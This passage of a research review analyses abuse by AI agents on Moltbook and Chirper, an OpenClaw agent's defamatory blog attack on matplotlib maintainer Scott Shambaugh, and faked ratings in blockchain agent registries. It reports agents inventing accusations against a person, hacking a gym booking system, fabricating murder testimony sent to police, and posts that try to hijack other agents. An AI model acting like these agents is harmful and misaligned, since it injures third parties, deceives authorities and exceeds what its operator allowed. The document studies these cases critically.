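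Bose gave the models the name of the experiment, and it remains unclear whether models act out a famous experiment that they recognise without being told its name. Public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas are at least as famous as Asch's line experiment, and training data contain many descriptions of how people play them. A model that cooperates more in public may be reproducing what it has read about human players. It could still behave that way on a real forum, but only if the forum resembles the game closely enough.

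Most of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. Newer models can also differ from one version to the next. On the same forum material, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 declined to respond at rates that differed by 28 percentage points overall and by 50 points in one Reddit community. A model update may therefore change how an agent treats critics, even if its name, persona file and operator stay the same.

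The operator's instructions usually outweigh these effects. When Zhang, Chu and Krishnan told models to refuse every challenge, most refused at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and Claude and Llama about 94 per cent. In Bose's experiment, one sentence describing the agent as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement removed conformity in all three models. The largest effect of visibility on a proprietary model in the forum experiment was 31 points, and a short line in a persona file could erase it. An operator can therefore make an agent rude without hiding its name from the model, and instructions are a more reliable way to make it polite than telling it that people are watching.

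## Measurements of social networks for AI agents

Posts on Moltbook are mainly useful for estimating how common abuse is and who produces it. Researchers can't use them to measure how a hidden or disposable name affects an agent, because every account hides its operator and is very easy to replace. Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times in its first 40 days, so some before-and-after comparisons are possible.

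### How much of the content is abuse

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days up to 9 March 2026 and labelled 2.5 million of them for toxicity. They classed 27.6 per cent of the labelled items as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Manipulative content, which included lavish flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, made up 17.3 per cent, malicious content 7.2 per cent and toxic content 3.1 per cent. Only the toxic category covers insults and harassment, and it can also include hostility towards people who aren't on the site.

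The scale comes from *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to posts from Moltbook's first days. *When Agents Talk*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), applied nearly the same definitions to a longer period.

| Study | What it labelled | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, up to 31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
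| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, up to 13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments, up to 9 March | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% |

Jiang and colleagues and 10a Labs both classified a little over 18 per cent of posts as harmful, but they disagree about how many of those posts were abuse. One account may explain much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues found that a single agent had published 4,535 near-identical posts at intervals of under ten seconds. These posts made up a tenth of their dataset, so the label their model gave to this one text could have changed a category's share by ten percentage points. They also found that the harmful share of posts peaked at 67 per cent during one hour on 31 January. Figures from the first week may therefore reflect a few scripts more than the behaviour of agents in general.

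The labels are also less reliable than the size of the datasets suggests. Two annotators working for Jiang and colleagues at first agreed only moderately on toxicity, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to between 0.71 and 0.75 after they discussed the difficult cases. They labelled 381 posts by hand, and GPT-5.2 labelled the remaining 44,000 or so after matching the annotators' labels on 92 per cent of those 381.

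Zerhoudi and colleagues started from all of these labels and describe them as the work of human experts, though experts made fewer than one in a hundred. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted the examples of each label into 20 clusters, and gave every new text the label of the nearest cluster. A rare label gets as many clusters as a common one, which probably inflates the count of rare labels. That could be why their share of malicious content is about five times as high as in the other two studies, although they also counted comments. 10a Labs had a cybersecurity specialist check the posts its model flagged as malicious and arrived at 1.5 per cent. The topic breakdown in Zerhoudi and colleagues' paper doesn't match its totals. Multiplying each topic's toxic share by its size and adding the results gives about 53,000 toxic items, not 78,110. Their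 3.1 per cent is best read as "a few per cent".

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.7 per cent of Moltbook content touched on safety, but its categories include discussions of consciousness, ethics and how to defend against attacks. A narrower search for attempts to trick or hijack other agents matched about 4 per cent of content. The paper also reports 646 posts hostile to humans and 13,644 friendly ones in the first nine days.

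### Insults that nobody answers

Agents on Moltbook seldom quarrel because they seldom return to a thread. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of agents whose posts drew comments never commented in their own thread, and that in 85.6 per cent of those threads no comment received a reply. The median first comment arrived 55 seconds after the post. An agent will usually not answer an insult, which removes the retaliation that may have spread bad conduct in World of Tanks. Agents probably failed to return because, until March, the checklist they fetched from Moltbook did not include looking for replies to their own posts.

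An argument classifier trained on human debates classified only 0.01 per cent of replies as conflicting with the message they answered. Since 3.1 per cent of items were toxic, the classifier may have missed most of the hostility, or most insults may have been unrelated to the post above them. Zerhoudi and colleagues favour the second explanation because only 29.8 per cent of toxic comments appeared under a toxic post. They conclude that the commenters brought the hostility with them.

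That figure can support the opposite conclusion. If only about 3 per cent of posts were toxic, toxic comments appeared under them roughly ten times as often as chance would predict, unless toxic posts drew far more comments than others. Agents may well have answered hostile posts with hostility, as they did in Wang and colleagues' simulated conversations.

### Ten accounts and their upvotes

Ten accounts out of 30,528 wrote 20.5 per cent of the toxic, manipulative or malicious items (141,258). Six of the ten each wrote between 13,000 and 16,400 such items, which made up between 63 and 66 per cent of each account's output. Independent operators would be unlikely to produce such similar numbers, so one person or one shared script may be behind all six. If so, a single source produced about 13 per cent of the harmful content on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't say how much of it was insults.

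The ten accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1. This is weak evidence of approval, because agents hardly ever downvoted anything. Across the site, posts received 163 upvotes for every downvote and comments received 785. Agents can evidently vote against harmful content, but few do so. Of the 218 downvotes, 165 went to one account whose output was 99 per cent harmful. In the first days of the site, Jiang and colleagues also saw agents consistently downvote posts that asked for explicitly unsafe actions.

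Some of the most popular hostile posts on Moltbook probably owed their scores to faked votes. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that posts containing attacks scored six times as high on average as other posts, but four posts with scores between 585,000 and 731,000 account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. Another post contained working code for casting 50 votes at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run a month longer, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook had presumably removed the fake votes.

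In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat changes names to escape a bad record that everyone can see. Harmful accounts on Moltbook in early 2026 barely acquired bad records, so their operators had no reason to replace them, and the ten accounts could go on posting under the same names.

### Abuse on Chirper

Chirper, launched in 2023, is an older network that resembles X and admits only AI agents as users. A person writes each agent a "backstory", and the agent chooses its own actions from a menu, such as posting, replying or following. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. They counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective, the classifier that Nudo and colleagues used with a stricter threshold. By that measure, 31 per cent of the agents made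 at least one toxic post.

That figure has the same weakness as the surveys that ask players whether they have ever met abuse. The average agent wrote about 219 posts. If every post had the same chance of being toxic, a rate of one in 600 would be enough for 31 per cent of agents to write at least one toxic post. An earlier study, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), found that over 97 per cent of content on Chirper scored below 0.5, so up to 3 per cent could have been toxic. But if 3 per cent of posts were toxic and spread evenly across agents, nearly every agent would have written one, so either the true rate was much lower or some accounts were far more toxic than others.

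The two studies disagree about which accounts produce most of the toxic content. *Are you in a Masquerade?* attributes a considerable part of it to a small proportion of accounts. Hashemi and Macy, whose data cover a longer period, found that most of it came from the many moderately toxic agents, as earlier research had found among people. If Hashemi and Macy are right, Riot's finding that ordinary players produced most of the abuse in League of Legends has a parallel among agents, and banning a few accounts would help less on Chirper than on Moltbook.

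Much of the toxic content on Chirper was about humans, who did not post there, rather than other agents. It often carried the hashtag #killallhumans. About 80 per cent of the agents that had posted something toxic received slightly more likes, views and comments on their other posts. The remaining 20 per cent received far more on their toxic posts.

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, tested whether abuse spread between agents on Chirper. They compared each comment with the post it answered and found that agents were more likely to write a toxic comment after answering toxic posts. They defined toxic as the top tenth of scores from the classifier Detoxify, so their study can't show how common abuse was.

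Their results fit contagion, but other explanations are possible. The chance that an agent has written at least one toxic comment must rise as it writes more comments, whatever it reads. The number of toxic comments an agent wrote also correlated almost equally with the number of toxic posts (0.749) and harmless posts (0.745) it had answered, which suggests that both correlations mostly reflect how active the agent was. Agents also chose which posts to answer, so one with a quarrelsome backstory may have sought out quarrels. Coppolillo and colleagues name the backstory as another important influence.

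Hashemi and Macy also tested a remedy on Chirper. They asked 500 agents that had posted toxic content whether they would share the same post again. Half first received a prompt to consider the harm it might do, and these were 43 per cent less willing. The prompt resembles Twitter's request to reconsider an offensive tweet, but Hashemi and Macy recorded only the agents' stated intentions and did not check their later posts.

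Chirper's models are also old. Nous-Capybara, an open model, generated 48 per cent of the content in Coppolillo and colleagues' data, and GPT-3.5 generated 35 per cent. Newer models may produce less abuse unprompted, or follow a hostile backstory more skilfully.

### Who is behind the accounts

Wiz's figure of about 17,000 owners implies that nearly all of Moltbook's early accounts shared an owner with others. Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Of the 106,916 X handles that owners had linked to their agents, only eight controlled more than one agent. The researchers concluded that Moltbook had a large number of people with one agent each, and no bot farms or coordinated operators.

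Both counts can be right, because one person can hold many X handles. The typical owner's X account had no followers. Of the owners' accounts, 98.8 per cent still had the default picture, and 71.1 per cent had neither a picture nor a description. Someone who wanted a hundred verified agents could open a hundred empty X accounts. The default-picture figure is so high that the researchers' crawler may have missed some profile details, but the handles are still weak evidence of 106,916 separate owners. The two counts also cover different accounts, since Wiz counted every registration in the first days, and most registered agents never posted.

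*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives further reasons for doubt. In the 7 February version, Li counted 18,651 X accounts behind 22,020 agents. Of these X accounts, 31 per cent had no followers, and 7 per cent had names made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic registration. By March, the median owner had no followers, so the share of owners without followers had apparently risen as the site grew.

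Names and timing also suggest that some agents share an operator. Li found that 6,823 agents, 31 per cent of the total, were in groups of three or more with the same base name, such as coalition_node with 167 members. That figure probably overstates how many agents share an operator, because separate people could easily choose a name like "Gpt". Zhang, Mei and colleagues combined shared names with duplicate text and simultaneous activity, and found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of agents. In the largest case, the same text for creating a cryptocurrency token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names.

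In the clearest example, four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 comments, almost all of them on 5 February. These made up nearly a third of all comments in Li's data up to that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Three of the accounts had also published posts with improbable scores of over half a million. After Moltbook intervened, the four accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1 to 0.5 per cent.

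Checking that a participant is a program doesn't prevent abuse. 10a Labs notes that an operator can have a language model solve Moltbook's puzzle and then post through the site's programming interface. The firm documented two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

### Timing and the viral posts

In its first week, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Li tried to work out whether people had prompted these posts. An OpenClaw agent left to run on its own wakes on a schedule, so it should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person may tell it to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap, and classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

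Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent above 1. Li then looked for the first appearance of six viral themes. Four, including the religion, appeared to come from people. The fifth, in which agents wrote fondly about "my human", came from Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". The evidence on the sixth was mixed. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account.

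The timing test can mistake regular agents for human-influenced ones. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and reset every agent's access key, so even an agent on a perfect schedule has a long gap in its record. Suppose an agent posts every four hours and one of its 30 gaps is a 44-hour outage. The mean gap is 5.3 hours and the standard deviation is 7.2 hours, which gives a score of 1.35. The test would class this agent as human-influenced, although a person intervened only to reconnect it. Li doesn't mention excluding the outage. The switch from a four-hour to a 30-minute schedule on 5 February would also make regular agents look irregular.

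Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still running in March and found irregular timing in 99. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too short for a person to produce.

Li mainly checked the method using Moltbook's outage. In the six hours after the site came back, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li infers that people had hurried to reconnect their agents. But the outage would have made the timing of many of these accounts irregular anyway. How long the outage lasted is also unclear. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart, and Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a burst of activity on 2 February, in the middle of that period. In the first version of Li's paper, irregular accounts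 were also more likely to have owners without followers and to post promotional text. Neither association held in the larger dataset of 12 February.

There is better evidence that people were behind some of the famous posts. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. In the first week, outsiders could also post as any agent. So Li is probably right about the best-known cases, but the timing data don't show how many ordinary posts people dictated.

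Activity by time of day is also ambiguous. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity in the first nine days peaked during American and European business hours, and inferred that people were running most agents by hand. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, reports nearly even activity throughout the day, with a modest rise between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC. People may have prompted their agents more while the site was a novelty.

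### Accounts that fall silent

Of 53,809 Moltbook accounts that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent were inactive in the last two days of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. They compare this with Reddit, where 50 to 60 per cent of new users remain after their first week. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because someone who posts once a week would often count as inactive over a two-day window. The largest group of silent accounts was last active around 1 and 2 February, close to when access keys were reset, and some owners may never have reconnected their agents.

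*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that 13.1 per cent of the authors in its 15-day sample were active every day, and the busiest wrote 6,384 posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a "disposable-agent model", but people may abandon accounts for reasons other than whitewashing. Someone who tries Moltbook for an evening and switches the agent off leaves the same trace as a harasser who moves to a new name. To tell them apart, researchers would need to link old and new accounts through the operator's network address or payment details, which only Moltbook or the model's maker might have.

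### Six changes to the rules

Agents fetch their instructions from Moltbook's server, and the Internet Archive kept copies of the files. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 of these copies, found six changes, and measured what agents did in the days before and after each one.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
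| 5 February | Agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts that drew a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | New accounts limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fell 88% |
| 14 February | Instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following | Posts rose 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
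| About 1 March | Checklist rewritten, with an instruction not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, while soft guidance fails unless it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. But the changes of 14 February and 1 March, which they count as successful hard limits, were written instructions that agents could ignore. The comment limit of 31 January was a hard limit but had no visible effect.

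The cap on new accounts is their best case. After it came in, the average new account's first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, so comments must have fallen from about 29 to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments can't easily explain that, because an account that would have made 29 comments can still make 20. The cap alone would explain the fall only if about one new account in fifty had been making nearly all the comments, at roughly 1,500 each on its first day, and then stopped at 20. But the site had supposedly limited every account to 100 comments a day since 31 January.

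More likely, agents across the site had stopped commenting. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February and fell below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, during the week Zerhoudi and colleagues used to measure the cap's effect. The new accounts also differed from earlier ones. There were 68,629 that week, up from 24,478 the week before, and many may have joined only to mass-produce posts. The average of 3.6 posts is above the cap of three, so Moltbook either didn't enforce the cap strictly or measured the first day differently from the researchers.

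The effect of the cryptocurrency instruction is also hard to isolate. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. By those figures, other posts fell by about 79 per cent in the same period. The instruction may have caused the small additional drop in cryptocurrency posts, but something else reduced posting of every kind. The cause may have been the end of a surge of bulk posting, which had reached 148,897 posts a day across the site just before the instruction appeared.

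The rewritten checklist of 1 March also followed a surge in posts. Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, still above the 12,176 a day in the week before 25 February. The exact date of the rewrite is uncertain, and the data end four days after the first archived copy of the new file.

The new checklist was also a test of whether agents follow guidance once it becomes an explicit step. It made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority and told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed. The share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, while the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly. Four days is a short time, but the agents were fetching the file every half hour, so they had many chances to read the new instructions.

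Zerhoudi and colleagues count Moltbook's puzzle of 25 February as a failure because spam rose after it. But Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, which spread posts more widely, so nobody can separate the two effects. The puzzle may have held back most of the surge, because a post became public only once it passed, and the share of posts that had passed fell from 60.3 to 27.6 per cent. Multiplying these shares by the daily totals gives about 7,300 verified posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it. The number of public posts therefore grew by about a fifth, while the number that agents submitted grew by 160 per cent. Some kind of check must already have been running before 25 February, since most posts had the verified label.

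None of the six comparisons measured insults or harassment, so they show at most how rules affect the volume of posts. Moltbook could run a much better test, because every agent downloads its instructions from the same server. It could send a rule to a randomly chosen half of the agents, enforce a cap on half of those who received the rule and half of those who didn't, and count toxic comments in all four groups.

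## Case reports: a personal attack by an unattributed agent, and faked ratings in an agent registry

The Moltbook studies count toxic posts but don't follow what happened to their targets. The best-documented attack by an AI agent on a particular person took place in February 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The target, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He described the attack in four posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

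### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib's maintainers had been receiving many poor contributions from AI tools, so they required a person who understood the code to vouch for each one. On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) noted that its profile displayed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the pull request, which addressed a task he had set aside for beginners. In his second post, he explained that he had spent longer describing the task than doing it would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code from anyone.

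Within hours the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog and linked to it from the closed request. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information. In the post, it accused him of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the quarrel, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

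This was abuse in the ordinary sense, a public insult aimed at a named person. Shambaugh also described it as a warning of blackmail to come. That goes further than the facts, because the agent published immediately and never offered to keep quiet in exchange for anything.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article containing quotations he had never written. It retracted the article and admitted that an AI tool had made them up. In the third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh contrasted this falsehood with the agent's. The reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement, knowing whom to blame, whereas nobody knew whom to blame for the agent. Marsili's argument that listeners punish liars by remembering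 them applies to Ars Technica, which has a name to protect, but not to an operator whom nobody can identify.

### What the operator said afterwards

The operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh quoted the message in his fourth post, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reprints that post. The operator called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders, and blog often so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking them. After it passed on complaints about the attack, they told it to "act more professional".

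The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The message, as Shambaugh reproduced it, also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", but whether they told the agent what to say is the point in dispute.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The account proposed the code, published the attack and later apologised | Public records on GitHub and the agent's blog |
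| It was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in | GitHub activity data that Shambaugh compiled and released |
| The persona file contained combative lines | The operator's copy, and a post on the agent's blog that matches it except for some missing lines |
| The agent switched between models from several companies | The operator's word |
| The operator did not order the attack or read it first | The operator's word, and a confused comment by the agent |

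The two copies of the persona file are not independent, because the operator could also post to the agent's blog. Outsiders can't check the rest either, because the operator deleted the machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had posed as an agent. Several details favour the first explanation. The agent's posts have straight apostrophes and the habits of AI prose, while the operator's message has curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes, so they probably had different authors. The research and the two long posts also came too fast for a person working alone. But regular activity shows only that a program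 was running, not who chose the subject, and an operator could suggest an attack with one short message in eight hours. Shambaugh had also called the agent autonomous in his first post, before he had the activity data or the operator's message.

His 5 per cent figure rests partly on a Tsinghua University estimate that people were behind 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook. That estimate appears to come from Li's timing test, which is too unreliable to add much support.

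### Whether anonymity shaped the attack

The agent's persona file explains its conduct better than its owner's anonymity does. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down" and not to let humans or AI bully it. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole", but that rule evidently had less effect. The file did not mention anonymity or the chance of being caught. In laboratory tests, too, a line or two of instructions could outweigh information in the prompt about who was watching.

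It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's standard persona file invites the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Some lines have misspellings that look human, while others read like AI text. The agent also spent time on Moltbook early on and could have picked up ideas there.

The agent used one name on GitHub and on its blog, kept that name after the attack, and listed among its lessons that blog posts create a permanent record. By the three properties, MJ Rathbun was a pseudonym with a public history, not a throwaway account. The operator, however, could drop the account without losing anything attached to their own name.

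Anonymity may have mattered more by allowing the operator to be careless. Someone whose own name was on the account would have had a stronger reason to read its posts, and probably to stop the agent when the attack became news. This operator left it running for six more days. The evidence can't rule out that the operator ordered the attack, in which case it looks more like ordinary disinhibition, with a person using a program to say what they would not say under their own name.

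Shambaugh, the target, contributes under his real name, so the agent could look up his record and personal details, much as players had done with the Blizzard employee who gave his name. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He had already removed his information from data brokers, he recognised the author as an agent, and he was able to publish a reply quickly.

### What the platforms could do

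GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, and could have removed them. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. Removing them would have taken down the attack, but the operator could have registered again. In his first post, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer runs such an agent is impossible in practice. Installing OpenClaw required no identification.

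The companies that made the models had little more control. Shambaugh believed that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked directly on their own websites. But the operator said the agent switched between several companies' models, so no single company saw everything it did. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its account went quiet.

Open-source projects have since had to decide what to do about such contributors. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a September 2026 study, found that 13.8 per cent of the AI policies it examined ban autonomous agents, and that some name OpenClaw. Matplotlib already had a rule of this kind before the attack, and enforcing it provoked the attack.

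### Other cases, and what a handful can show

Other reports describe agents harming outsiders without insulting them. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent was trying to move its own user up the list. The stranger was an obstacle to a task, as Shambaugh had been, but the agent did not attack them personally.

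In October, the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агент Anthropic сочинил показания по делу об убийстве* (Antipov, 2026) described an Anthropic agent that made up testimony in a murder case and sent it to the police without being asked. A spam filter caught the message before investigators saw it. The company that made the agent is publicly known, so agents can produce harmful falsehoods even without a hidden owner.

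Techdirt reported that an August ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, treats a person, not the software agent, as the one who gains access under the federal hacking law. The difficult part is deciding which person. The ruling concerned hacking, not defamation, but Shambaugh would have faced the same difficulty if he had wanted to sue.

When Matias asked in November for examples of harassment by agents, he linked to one, Shambaugh's, which was by then nine months old. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists six reports of that case: four of Shambaugh's own posts, a news article, and Ars Technica's retraction. Most of what anyone knows about the best-documented case therefore comes from its target, who had the skills to gather evidence and a blog to publish it on.

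This one case shows that an agent with a mild persona file can produce a researched personal attack, whoever suggested it, but not how often that happens. Shambaugh wrote that hundreds of thousands of personal computers had the software, but dividing one attack by that number would give a meaningless rate, because nobody knows how many other attacks went unnoticed. Many targets would take the author for a person, and many would not publish anything. Press reports can't be used to estimate the number either, because strange cases get far more coverage than dull ones.

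### Ratings without an owner check

MJ Rathbun's public record was accurate but could not be traced to a person. Registries for AI agents are supposed to make such records useful by letting a program check an unfamiliar agent's history before dealing with it. ERC-8004 is a standard for these registries on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. The first registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, the day after Moltbook's launch. Anyone with a wallet, an account that software can create in moments, can register an agent, and nobody checks who the owner is.

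Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 registrations and all of the about 155,000 ratings on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They also collected transaction fees, the files describing each agent, and payments made through x402, a system that lets programs pay one another.

As on Moltbook, there are far more registrations than working agents. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The top 1 per cent of wallets held 58.5 per cent of Ethereum's agents. The agents in one wallet don't always have the same operator, because some platforms register agents on behalf of others. Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

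The registry stores each identity as a token that its owner can transfer. Ratings are attached to the identity, so anyone who bought it would also get its ratings. Xiong and colleagues did not look for such sales, but they found a much cheaper way to get good ratings.

### The price of a reputation

The registry's only rule against faking is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it, and an owner can get round this by using a new wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain had no payment proof or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, so this doesn't prove that their ratings were false.

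The registry can return the average of whichever ratings a reader selects. Because it hardly limits the size of a rating, one reviewer can move an unfiltered average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the single rating that brings the average to a target *t* is:

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 would reach 90 with one rating of 140. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

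Capping ratings at 100 would make the attack only slightly harder. The agent with ten ratings would then need five perfect scores to reach 90, and Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one. Excluding the small cost of funding a new wallet, the median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median paid agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, 259 times the fee. An attacker might not capture all of that, but almost any gain would cover the fee.

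Damaging a rival's record costs the same as improving one's own. A false bad rating resembles the attack on Shambaugh more than false praise does, although it lowers a program's score rather than attacking a person.

The standard's designers anticipated some of this and warn against averaging all ratings. They expect readers to choose reviewers they trust or use outside services that do so. Xiong and colleagues reply that the system for judging reviewers does not yet exist. Readers would also have trouble comparing the ratings, since some reviewers enter stars, others enter yes or no, and some on Base enter revenue in dollars.

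### How many reviewers were independent

To look for Sybil attacks, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first sent it money. If several reviewers' wallets led back to the same source, the researchers flagged those reviewers as a coordinated group. They then recalculated the scores without the flagged reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
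| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentages for BNB Smart Chain are based on very few wallets, and about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all of its 29,444 ratings. Ethereum had the largest share of ratings from unflagged reviewers, who made up a quarter of its reviewers but wrote more than half of its ratings.

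A shared source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because people who withdraw from the same cryptocurrency exchange can receive their first money from the same wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as sources, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) more fairly describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate" campaigns. The method can also miss an operator who funds each wallet from a different source.

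The payment data give another reason to doubt that all the flagged ratings were fake. On Base, 770 ratings declared a proof of payment, and the researchers flagged 713 of them. Yet 669 of the declared proofs point to real payments, so at least about 600 flagged ratings must refer to real payments. Those reviewers may have been genuine customers who happened to share a source of money, operators paying their own agents, or people copying somebody else's public payment number. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

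The individual groups are more convincing evidence of faked ratings than the totals, because their reviewers behaved more uniformly than independent customers would be likely to. One source on BNB Smart Chain funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Most of the scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never did anything again.

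Faked ratings did not always improve an agent's score. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, praise went especially to agents that offered a service, which might win customers with a good score. On Base, agents with no description received flagged ratings about as often as working agents did, which looks more like bulk posting than an effort to promote particular agents.

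The same owner can also avoid a bad record by moving between blockchains. Each has its own ratings, and among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.05). The registries have kept growing, and Zhang, Luo and Kate put the number of agent identities on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

### An ownerless record and a purchased one

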